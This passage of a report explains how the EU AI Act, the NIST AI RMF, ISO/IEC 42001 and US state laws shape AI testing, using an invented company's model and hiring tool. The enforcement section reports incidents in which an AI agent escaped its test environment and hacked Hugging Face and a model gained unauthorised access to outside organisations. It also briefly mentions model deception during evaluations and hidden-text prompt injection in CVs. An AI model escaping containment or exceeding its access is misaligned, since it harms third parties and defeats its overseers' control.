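The appendix also covers elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full ability during a test. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use methods that are at least state of the art and guard against both weak elicitation and deception by the model. The effort must match what a likely attacker could do. If that attacker is a well-funded criminal group, the evaluators should give the model the tools, computing time and extra training that such a group could afford.

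The number of attempts allowed can by itself change an evaluation's result. The institute found that developers' published chemical and biological results included "pass@5" scores, which count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. A model that solves a task in 20% of independent attempts has a 67% chance of solving it at least once in five. An attacker who can check the answers and try up to five times has that 67% chance, so a single-attempt evaluation would badly understate the risk.

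According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must also bring in independent external evaluators unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or they cannot find a suitable evaluator after reasonable efforts.

### Signing the Code or finding another way

By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The European Commission's FAQ entry *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* states that most providers of the most advanced models have signed.

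Under Article 55, providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing the provider's measures with the Code's, and warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information.

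The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, notes that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of conformity. A signatory can point to the Code as evidence, but the Commission may still find that its testing fell short of Article 55. The invented company should probably sign anyway, because it would otherwise have to design an equivalent process and justify every difference from the Code, with no obvious saving.

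### Who sets the bar

Critics object that "state of the art" lets developers set the difficulty of their own tests. The invented company wrote its own tiers, built its own practice network and chose its own safety margin. A rival could define the same tier as 80% success on an easier network and describe its process in the same terms. Defenders reply that any test fixed in law would soon be obsolete, an argument El Filali and Bedar make about evaluation rules in general.

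The defenders have the better case on tests, but it doesn't settle who should choose the thresholds. The Code doesn't specify an unacceptable outcome, such as a model that lets a novice carry out a particular kind of attack, though lawmakers could do so and still let developers choose how to test for it.

The phrase lets a regulator object when a company's tests are weaker than other companies' tests. But only the AI Office sees enough of the frameworks and Model Reports to make that comparison well. If the whole industry tests badly, comparison doesn't help, and the regulator needs tests of its own.

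### What the AI Office can do, and what it has done

The duties in Article 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It now has four main powers over providers of general-purpose models, which it exercises through the AI Office. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists them by article.

| Article | Power | Example for the invented company |
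|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | The Office asks for the logs behind the 41% result |
| 92 | Evaluate the model and demand access to it | The Office, or experts it appoints, attacks the practice network with the company's model |
| 93 | Order measures, including restriction, withdrawal or recall | The company must add safeguards or stop offering the model in the EU |
| 101 | Impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3% of its revenue is $18 million |

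The Commission can also fine a provider that gives incomplete or misleading answers or refuses access to its model, so a provider that withholds a bad test result risks a fine.

The AI Office describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool of choice and has held them since 2025. Its first formal step came on 24 August 2026, when it sent providers a document titled "Simple request for information". Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in the EU.

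Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the safety requests covered how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can issue a second one and then a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

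The Commission hardened its tone in September after a series of incidents involving AI agents. A spokesman said providers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, Cornelißen reported. In October Virkkunen disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. These concerned two incidents from the summer, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarised a Euronews report. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The two companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office had judged them insufficient.

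Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. The Act's text supports both answers. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. But Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development, and testing is part of development. The invented company would be wise to assume its practice network falls within the Act, and to make sure a model attacking it cannot reach a real network.

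The reported uses of the new powers have so far been requests for information, and some observers want more. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* covered an open letter urging the Commission to use its powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, expected the first three to six months to "set the tone for years". Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from a company's blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

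The AI Office needs good tests and people to run them if it is to make much use of its power to evaluate models. In July 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help over three years. Five of the tender's six lots covered weapons-related risks, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and broader social risks, and the sixth was for software to evaluate agents. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office. The Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist whose subjects include model testing, as Lead Scientific Adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is already testing frontier models. By 10 September it had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Cornelißen reported.

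### Testing the hiring tool

A system that ranks job applicants is high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists recruitment as a sensitive use. Some listed systems can avoid this classification if they pose no significant risk, but not if they profile people, as this one does.

Article 9 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires providers to maintain a risk management system throughout an AI system's life. They must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risks are acceptable. They must also test the AI system before putting it on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose.

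The company therefore has to write down the measure and the pass mark before it sees the results. For the benchmark of 1,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, it might require 95% confidence that the tool ranks the two CVs differently in no more than 2% of pairs. If the tool ranks 15 pairs differently, it fails this threshold. The observed rate is only 1.5%, but with a sample of this size the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.3%.

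Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For the hiring tool, those could mean three groups of tests:

- Accuracy: does the tool pick out the applicants whom experienced recruiters, or later job performance, would favour?
- Robustness: does the ranking stay the same if a CV has an unusual layout or a few spelling mistakes?
- Cybersecurity: can an applicant reach the top by hiding instructions in white text?

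The provider must state in the instructions for use the system's accuracy levels and the measures it used. An employer comparing two hiring tools could then see that one supplier measured agreement with recruiters and the other measured job performance. Neither article sets a minimum score.

The Act covers bias mainly in Article 10, which requires providers to examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination. A company can't check how its tool treats an ethnic group without knowing who belongs to it, and European privacy law restricts the use of such data. The Digital Omnibus permits it where strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias, on several conditions. The company must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. It must not pass the sensitive data to anyone else, and it must delete them once it has corrected the bias.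 The CV pairs are synthetic, so the company should try them first and record what it could not learn from them.

### Self-assessment and the missing standards

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Some products need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority. Among the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as those for remote face recognition, can require one. A company that provides a hiring tool can assess it itself. It checks its quality management and technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database.

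The EU's requirements are much broader than New York City's independent bias audit, but here the company marks its own paper.

Harmonised standards are supposed to make that self-assessment more than a matter of opinion. Following one gives the company a presumption of conformity, which a regulator who disagreed would have to overcome. Without a standard, the company has to justify 1,000 pairs of CVs and a 2% limit from first principles.

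In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The two bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025. The first draft to reach public consultation was prEN 18286, on quality management, in October 2025. It covers how a provider organises its work, including its testing procedures, but doesn't supply test questions or a pass mark for a hiring tool. Engineers will find the separate drafts on bias and on accuracy and robustness more useful.

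In July 2026 the Omnibus cited the late standards as a main reason for postponing the high-risk rules. It also required the Commission to have standards, guidance or other support ready in time for the new dates. If the standards don't arrive, the Commission can adopt "common specifications", its own technical rules with the same legal benefit.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which suppliers may offer the company, gives no presumption of conformity under the Act, even if it sounds as though it does. A finished European standard gives none either until it is cited in the Official Journal. The company should check the Journal for a citation before paying for a certificate or standard in order to gain that presumption.

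### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

The rules for hiring tools would have applied from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus moved them back by 16 months.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Article 55 and other duties for general-purpose models released from this date |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
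| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk systems in listed uses, including hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Last date for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Systems already on the market when the rules for them take effect are exempt until their design changes significantly. A hiring tool that the company launches in the EU in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale without meeting Articles 9 and 15, while a competitor's identical tool launched in January 2028 would have to meet them.

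The exemption may not last long for a tool built on a frontier model. The company will want to switch to a newer model, perhaps within months, and the switch can change how the tool ranks every applicant. The amended text does not specify whether switching models counts as a significant change in design, but a cautious company would assume that it does. If the company sells the tool to public employers such as city councils, it has to comply by August 2030 in any case.

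### How both routes apply to the company

Under the Omnibus, the AI Office supervises both products. National authorities oversee most high-risk systems, but the AI Office has sole authority over a system built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, with some exceptions that do not include hiring. If another firm had licensed the model from the company and built the tool, a national authority would oversee the tool.

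For the hiring tool, the AI Office can order access, inspect the company's premises in the EU and take copies of its records. It can impose fines on the same scale as those for the model, and periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover to force the company to cooperate. With annual turnover of $600 million, the company could face periodic penalties of up to about $82,000 a day.

Employers that use the tool remain under national supervision, which member states have been slow to set up. They had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which authority would act as the contact point, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 had reportedly done so.

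The company's most urgent task is to complete the model's framework. A signatory must do this within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before launch. The company should have notified the Commission around the start of training, so it needs the framework long before it has a finished model to test. It could use the outline that METR (2025) drew up from the Code as a starting point.

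The company could use one framework for both the Code and the American state laws, but its California tests would not be enough for Europe. The Code lists harmful manipulation, which California's definition of catastrophic risk omits, so the company also needs to test whether its model can deceive or pressure people on a large scale. Its cyber tests need to cover more too, because California's definition covers attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, while the Code also covers help for human attackers. The company should run the hospital scenario twice, once with the model working alone and once with a moderately skilled person directing it.

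The company has about a year before the high-risk rules apply to its hiring tool. It can start by setting its measures and pass marks and running the CV test on the current version. If it later replaces the underlying model, those results will be a baseline for judging how much the tool has changed.

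## Using voluntary frameworks, and how they gain legal force

The hypothetical company may need to follow the NIST AI Risk Management Framework to defend itself against the Texas attorney general or to win a bank as a customer, even though nobody will fine it for ignoring the framework.

Congress told NIST in 2020 to produce a voluntary resource for managing AI risks, as NIST explains in its roadmap, and the agency published version 1.0 in January 2023. The core of the framework is 72 short statements of what an organisation should have in place. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) groups them under four functions:

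- **Govern** (19 statements) covers the organisation itself: who is responsible for AI risks, how much risk it tolerates, and how it retires a system safely.
- **Map** (18) covers the setting. For the hiring tool, the company would write down who will use it, for which jobs, and what could happen to applicants it ranks wrongly.
- **Measure** (22) covers testing and monitoring.
- **Manage** (13) covers decisions. The company determines whether to release the tool, which risks to reduce first, and who can switch it off.

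NIST does not intend the list as a checklist, and it lets organisations adopt just some of the statements. A company that adopted ten could therefore truthfully claim to use the framework.

### What Measure expects a company to write down

Measure 2.1 is the entry that matters most to a tester. It reads in full: "Test sets, metrics, and details about the tools used during TEVV are documented." Several nearby entries add to this record. For the hiring tool, the record might look like this.

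| Entry | What to record | Example for the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 1.1 | The risks the company measures, and those it will not or cannot measure | It measures bias by sex and ethnicity, but not by disability, which a name on a CV does not reveal |
| Measure 1.3 | The part played by people who did not build the system | A team from another department reran the CV test |
| Measure 2.1 | Test sets, metrics and tools | The 1,000 pairs of CVs, the share of pairs ranked differently, and the versions of the model and the harness |
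| Measure 2.3 | Performance in conditions like those of real use | Some test CVs are badly scanned, because real ones are |
| Measure 2.5 | Where the results stop applying | The company tested only English CVs for office jobs |
| Measure 2.11 | Results on fairness and bias | The tool ranked 15 of the 1,000 pairs differently |
| Measure 2.13 | Whether the test itself works | The company ran the test on a deliberately biased copy of the tool, to see whether it would detect the bias |

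NIST also publishes an online Playbook of suggested actions. Its chapter on the Measure function suggests recording why the company chose a metric and which metrics it considered but did not use. An outsider could then see whether the company had tried three measures of bias and reported the most flattering. The Playbook also recommends setting acceptable limits, planning what to do when the system exceeds them, and breaking results down by group. The framework itself says, in its discussion of validity, that a company should pair any accuracy figure with a clearly defined, realistic test set that represents the expected conditions of use.

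But a firm that tested only 20 pairs and allowed the tool to rank 30% of them differently could satisfy Measure 2.1 by writing that down. Anyone who read the record would easily see the weakness, but the framework does not require the firm to show it to anyone.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) reports that the framework is also being revised. It adds that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Govern 3, on workforce diversity, and Measure 2.12, on environmental impact, seem most likely to be affected. The company should record which version it followed, because "the latest version" may soon refer to a different list.

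### The Generative AI Profile

The 2023 framework covers every kind of AI, including simple scoring software. In July 2024 NIST added the Generative AI Profile, a companion for systems that produce text, images or other content. It identifies twelve risk areas that generative AI creates or worsens, and proposes more than 200 actions linked to the four functions (Dhiman, 2026, *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*).

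The twelve risks include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and "confabulation", NIST's word for confidently stated falsehoods. The Profile covers both of the invented company's products because the hiring tool runs on the frontier model. If the tool summarizes each applicant, for example, the company would need to check the summaries for made-up qualifications.

The Profile deals more directly with engineers' work than the parent framework does. One of its actions is for developers to avoid inferring a system's abilities from narrow, unsystematic or anecdotal assessments, which rules out approving the hiring tool just because a few colleagues tried it and liked the results.

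### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

NIST doesn't certify anyone against its framework. A company that wants a certificate to show its customers usually uses ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. The standard sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, records and reviews an organisation uses to control its AI work. An annex lists 38 controls under nine objectives. Accredited bodies issue the certificates, which typically last three years, with a surveillance audit each year.

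Suppose an auditor visits the invented company in March. The company's written procedure requires a bias test before each release and a manager's signature on the result. The auditor picks three past releases, finds three signed reports and recommends certification. In June the company moves the hiring tool to a newer model. In the CV test, the tool now ranks 60 of the 1,000 pairs differently, four times as many as before. The manager records the result, accepts the risk and signs. The company has followed its procedure, so its certificate remains valid, and a customer who sees it in July learns nothing from it about the 60 pairs.

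At the next surveillance audit, the auditor may well ask why the manager accepted that result, but the standard sets no numerical threshold for accepting it. Dhiman explains that the standard leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to context, contracts or the law. The certificate shows that somebody was responsible for the decision and that a record of it should exist. A careful customer would check which products and departments the certificate covers and then ask for the test report.

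Consultants often sell "crosswalks", tables that match each ISO control to a NIST statement and an article of the EU AI Act. Dhiman finds these useful but sometimes misleading, because the ISO standard governs an organisation's management system, the NIST framework its handling of risk, and the Act a particular AI system on the market. A company can reuse the same bias report for all three, but meeting one set of requirements doesn't mean it has met the others.

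### How a NIST zero draft could become an international standard

Neither document explains in any detail how to plan a test. NIST hopes to fill part of that gap through its zero drafts, which it announced in March 2025. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) sets out the route for the one on TEVV:

1. NIST publishes an outline and collects comments. Those received by 12 September 2025 fed into the first full draft.
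2. NIST writes the full text and invites comments on that too.
3. It submits the result to INCITS/AI, the committee led by the private sector that represents the United States in SC 42, the international AI standards committee.
4. INCITS/AI decides whether to propose the draft, and SC 42 decides whether to take it up.
5. If SC 42 does so, national delegations negotiate the text under the usual ISO/IEC rules.

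NIST controls the text until the third step. After that, it expects to have no more influence than a typical contributor to a national delegation, and it does not plan to maintain the document.

Whoever writes the first version still has an advantage, especially in setting definitions. The outline treats evaluation as the broad term and testing as one method of evaluation, which must follow a strictly specified and repeatable procedure. If the standard keeps that definition, an informal session in which staff try to trick a chatbot would count as evaluation but not as testing, and a supplier whose contract required "testing" under the standard would have to do more. The outline also criticises how people in AI use "red teaming", which conflicts with its use in other fields.

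NIST plans the standard as a general framework for choosing tests, with worked examples and a survey of methods in two appendices. The finished standard is unlikely to give engineers a method or a pass mark, because NIST considers the field too unsettled. NIST leaves more specific advice to its own guidance, such as NIST AI 800-2 on automated benchmarks. A separate zero draft will cover the documentation of models and datasets, according to NIST (2025).

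In *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a report written for NIST, Lane (2026) observes that AI standards often come out after the technology is already on the market. She also finds no shared method for measuring whether the standards increase innovation or trust.

### Safe harbours in Texas and Colorado

A legislature can give a voluntary document legal weight by rewarding companies that follow it. Texas did this in the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), in force since 1 January 2026. The act forbids a short list of intentional abuses, including developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $200,000 for a violation that the company cannot cure.

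Summaries of TRAIGA often describe a safe harbour for anyone who follows NIST, but the text is narrower. It protects a defendant that discovers its own violation in one of four ways:

- feedback from a developer, deployer or other person
- testing, including red teaming
- following guidelines from state agencies
- an internal review, provided that the defendant substantially complies with the latest Generative AI Profile or another recognised risk management framework

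Suppose an engineer at the invented company, at a client's request, sets the hiring tool to reject applicants over 50. If a red team finds the setting, the company can use the defence without having followed any framework. If an internal review finds it, the company must also show that it substantially complied with the Profile or an equivalent. If a journalist finds it first, the company cannot use this defence, even if it followed the Profile.

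The word "substantially" will matter in any such case, because it is not obvious how much of a document with some 200 suggestions a company must follow to comply. The company's best evidence would be the kind of file that Measure 2.1 describes. Because the act refers to the most recent version of the Profile, a federal agency can change what the Texas defence requires by editing its own guidance.

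Such protection can disappear quickly, as it did in Colorado. The state's 2024 AI Act, SB 24-205, dealt with discrimination in important decisions such as hiring. It recognised both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for an affirmative defence, which the accused company has to prove. Dhiman reports that Colorado repealed and replaced the act in 2026. A company that bought a certificate for that defence now has to check whether the replacement law offers an equivalent, and it cannot rely on guides that still quote the 2024 text.

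### Government purchasing and false claims

A government can also write a voluntary document into its contracts. The best-established example is in cybersecurity, where NIST's SP 800-171 lists security measures for sensitive information held outside government. NIST has no power to impose these measures on a private firm. But since the end of 2017, the Defense Department's standard contract terms have required contractors that hold such information to implement them. A firm that declines these terms loses the work.

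Dhiman describes NIST's AI framework as an increasingly expected baseline among federal agencies and in their purchasing. Such an expectation is much weaker than a contract clause. The hypothetical company should read each tender to see whether it must only describe its approach to risk or must promise specific tests.

A supplier that falsely claims to have kept such a promise can end up paying more than the testing would have cost. MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, reported in 2021 that it had scored 104 for its implementation of SP 800-171, on a scale from −203 to 110. In July 2022 an outside consultant put the score at −142. The company did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after it received a government subpoena. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle allegations under the False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for government money.

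Prosecutors could compare one number with another, but the AI Risk Management Framework produces no score, so a claim to be "aligned with NIST" would be much harder to disprove. A claim that the company ran the CV test before every release can be checked against its records, and the company should make sure its sales staff know which claims those records support.

The same risk exists outside government contracts. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. Independent testing had found it only 53% accurate on general content. No law required Workado to test its product or publish the results, but general consumer law prohibited it from misleading buyers about them.

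### Bank supervision

Bank supervision is a less direct route to legal force. On 19 February 2026 the US Treasury released the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which adapts NIST's framework to finance. Committees of regulators and financial firms developed it, according to the Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use*. The framework expands NIST's 72 statements into 230 control objectives, which are not mandatory (Illinois Lawyer Now, 2026).

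An institution first fills in a questionnaire that places it in one of four stages, from "initial" (limited use of AI) to "embedded" (AI throughout the organisation). The stage determines how many of the 230 objectives apply, as Schneider Downs' *Navigating the Cyber Risk Institute’s Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* explains. A reference guide gives examples of effective evidence for each objective.

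The extra detail is clearest on privacy. NIST's Measure 2.10 calls for organisations to examine and document a system's privacy risk. The financial version adds mechanisms for handling incidents such as data breaches, and procedures for tracking whether people have consented to the use of their data.

The framework gains some force because examiners regularly inspect banks. Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* adds that state regulators look to such guidance to understand emerging best practice, even if federal oversight has become less aggressive.

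On 4 November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal supervisor of national banks, published a framework for examining banks' use of AI, which it now officially calls "super intelligence". The framework suggests stronger controls where a failure would do more harm, however simple the software. For example, a basic program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents (OCC, 2026).

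The law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the framework creates no enforceable standards or new expectations, but shows what examiners may consider, including testing and supplier management. A bank cannot be fined for departing from the framework, but it will have a problem if an examiner asks how it tested an AI customer-service agent and it has no answer. Many banks will prefer to prepare that answer in advance.

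### Private contracts

The invented company is not a bank, but it will encounter these documents if it sells to one. The Treasury framework includes objectives for choosing AI suppliers and monitoring their contracts. A bank that wants the company's model for customer service will probably pass some of that work on to the company by asking for test results before signing and a promise to report later changes. The company would then have to give the bank those results under ordinary contract law, though it has no obligation to the Treasury.

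Large technology buyers do the same. Microsoft's supplier programme has required ISO/IEC 42001 certification from suppliers whose AI systems it classes as having sensitive uses. The standard is voluntary, but these suppliers need the certificate to sell to Microsoft.

A contract can also make up for the certificate's weakness. The bank could require the company to rerun a named test whenever it changes the model, send the full result within ten days, and let the bank end the contract if the score falls below an agreed level. No public framework described here is that specific. But only the bank could enforce these terms, and applicants or account holders harmed by the system would often not know the terms existed.

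### Courts and the standard of care

In a negligence suit, the court has to decide whether the company took reasonable care. A voluntary standard can help a jury decide, even if the defendant never adopted it. In *Elledge v. Richland/Lexington School District Five*, a child was hurt on playground equipment at a South Carolina school. The trial judge kept the jury from hearing about federal playground guidelines and an industry standard. In 2002 the state's Supreme Court held that this evidence was relevant to the standard of care, although neither document was binding on the school.

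A lawyer for a rejected job applicant could use the NIST framework in the same way. If the company had never measured bias, the lawyer could show the jury Measure 2.11 and ask why the company hadn't followed it.

Following common practice is not a complete defence either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried such radios at the time, but the court held that an entire industry's practice can fall short of reasonable care. An AI developer that followed the framework could likewise be held liable if it skipped a cheap test that would have revealed the danger.

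### Whether voluntary rules are enough

Supporters of voluntary frameworks point out that agencies can write and extend them quickly. NIST published the Generative AI Profile 18 months after the main framework, and in November 2026 it released its draft on uplift studies without waiting for Congress. The European Union, by contrast, had to amend a statute when its technical standards were late. Companies also share more when they don't fear a penalty, and more than 100 financial institutions helped develop the Treasury's framework.

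How quickly a framework changes depends on who wants the change. The revision of the main framework began with a White House instruction about politically disputed subjects rather than new findings about testing. If an agency can add a useful test without legislation, it can also remove one that way.

Critics worry more about companies that decline to adopt voluntary frameworks. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that developers now decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough, and that courts lack a common standard for judging liability. It proposes that the government set hazard levels with required safeguards for each, modeled on the rules for nuclear sites and biological laboratories.

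The critics are right that a voluntary framework cannot bind a developer that ignores it, and every route described above leaves out some developers. Purchasing rules affect only suppliers to the government, bank supervision affects only banks and their suppliers, and a negligence case comes after the harm. A safe harbour mainly attracts companies that already fear being sued. This is poor coverage for risks on the scale of a biological weapon, and a good reason to require testing by law.

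Without specifying the tests itself, a statute could require a developer to follow the framework's advice on recording metrics and test conditions, and to show the records to a regulator. Setting the pass mark is harder, because a body that issues voluntary guidance has no authority to decide how much danger the public must accept, and so far NIST has sensibly not tried to.

For now, the invented company should organise its test records around Measure and use the Generative AI Profile for both products, since the cost is modest and Texas refers to the Profile by name. It can wait to buy an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate until a customer asks for one. It needs the Treasury framework only if it wants banks as customers. If it does, it should prepare the evidence before the first bank sends its questionnaire.

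## Turning a legal requirement into a test that can be run

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires the invented company's hiring tool to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, but an engineer can't run a test on the word "appropriate". To get from the article to a number in the company's records, somebody has to work through seven steps:

1. Copy out the duty word for word and note which product it applies to.
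2. Name the property that the duty protects.
3. Define that property so that two people checking the same result would agree on whether it is present.
4. Collect or write the test items.
5. Choose a metric, the rule that turns the results into a number.
6. Set a pass mark before running the test.
7. Record what the test leaves out, and why.

The law provides the first step and usually some indication of the second. The company has to decide the rest. For the hiring tool, it might make the following decisions.

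| Step | Accuracy | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Article 15: "an appropriate level of accuracy" | Article 15: "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" |
| Property | The tool finds the suitable applicants | The layout or spelling of a CV does not decide who gets an interview |
| Definition | An applicant is suitable if two experienced recruiters, working separately, both say so | An applicant stays on or off the shortlist when only layout and spelling change |
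| Test items | 1,000 past applications for office jobs, 100 of them from suitable applicants | The same applications, each with a new layout and five spelling mistakes |
| Metric | Share of the shortlist that is suitable, or share of suitable applicants who reach it | Share of all applicants whose result stays the same, or share of shortlisted applicants who keep their place |
| Pass mark | 80% | 95% for all applicants, or 90% for shortlisted ones |
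| Left out | Other languages, manual jobs, applicants whom both recruiters misjudged | Deliberate tricks such as hidden text, which belong under cybersecurity |

The third step largely determines the test's construct validity, which is how well it measures what the company says it measures. Job performance is closer to what employers care about than a recruiter's opinion is. But the company has performance records only for people who got the job, so it could not see the tool's worst mistakes, which would be rejecting good applicants. Recruiters can judge all 1,000 applications, though they bring their own prejudices. EPIC's *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, a guide from a privacy organisation, lists this kind of problem under NIST's Measure 2.5 and recommends documenting the assumptions behind a measurement so that a stand-in reflects the real concept. Here the company would write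 down that it is treating two recruiters' agreement as a measure of suitability.

For the last step, NIST suggests that organisations justify each decision not to measure a risk. For example, an organisation might write, "We did not test Polish CVs because no customer recruits in Polish." A later reader can check whether this is still true, since it would no longer hold once a customer that recruits in Polish signs up.

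### When two reasonable metrics disagree

Suppose the tool shortlists 60 of the 1,000 applicants, and 50 of those 60 are suitable. Its precision, the share of the shortlist that is suitable, is 83%, which passes the 80% mark. But there were 100 suitable applicants, so its recall, the share of them who reached the shortlist, is only 50%, well below the mark.

Either metric is defensible. An employer cares about precision because unsuitable candidates waste interview time, while an applicant cares about recall because it reflects the chance that a qualified person is shortlisted. The company could reverse both verdicts without improving the tool. If it lengthened the shortlist to 150 people and 85 of them were suitable, recall would rise to 85% and precision would fall to 57%.

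Accuracy in the everyday sense, the share of all decisions that are right, is less useful than either measure. The tool with the 60-person shortlist gets 94% of its decisions right, but a program that rejected everybody would get 90% right.

The robustness test has the same problem. The testers change the formatting of one CV at a time and add five typing errors to it, leave the other 999 unchanged, and check whether that applicant's result changes. Suppose 15 of the 60 applicants shortlisted for interview lose their place and nobody gains one. Then 98.5% of all applicants get the same result as before, which passes the 95% mark, but only 75% of the shortlisted applicants keep their place, which fails the 90% mark.

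The company should report both figures for each property, but it must also decide which ones can block a release. Recall and the figure for shortlisted applicants are the better choices, because the Act's risk rules protect people's rights and an applicant whom the tool wrongly drops will usually never find out, whereas an employer notices a bad shortlist at the first interview.

### NIST's TEVV-Athlon

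In August 2026 NIST published a draft method for making these decisions in order, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), and took comments on it until 6 October. The framework applies to anything from a simple statistical model to an AI agent. An organisation uses it to build its own assessment, which NIST calls a TEVV-Athlon. The risk consultant Marks (2026) points out in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* that the framework contains no standard list of tests that every system must pass.

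In the assessment, testers put the system through Events and use Tools, which together produce data on Blocks. Blocks relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. For the hiring software, an Event might be a two-week trial in which recruiters use it on real vacancies. A Tool might be the questionnaire they fill in afterwards, and a Block might be how often they overruled a bad ranking.

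The method has four stages:

1. **Articulate and organise.** The company writes down what it needs to know. "Is the tool accurate?" is too vague. "Will a qualified applicant with an unusual CV still reach the shortlist?" is specific enough to plan around.
2. **Define and construct.** It defines its concepts, then chooses the Events and Tools that will produce evidence on each one. Steps two to five of the list above mostly belong here.
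3. **Apply and measure.** It runs the Events and collects the data.
4. **Synthesise and interrogate.** It puts the results together and asks what they support.

An older NIST project used a similar combination. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe the pilot of ARIA, NIST's programme for assessing the risks and impacts of AI. Five organisations submitted seven applications, which NIST tested in three scenarios called TV Spoilers, Meal Planner and Pathfinder. Each scenario had three levels of testing: model testing, then red teaming, then field testing. The assessment drew on human labels of the recorded conversations and on questionnaires for the testers, so it could pick up a poor user experience even when an application scored well in model testing.

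The pilot team combined all this evidence in "measurement trees". *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains that each point in such a tree summarises the points below it by a method the user chooses. That choice can decide whether a system passes. The hiring tool had a precision of 83% and a recall of 50%, and 75% of shortlisted applicants kept their place. The average of these figures is 69% and the lowest is 50%, so with an overall pass mark of 60% the tool passes on the average and fails on the minimum. The advantage of a tree is that readers can see which score is low and how far it is from the summary.

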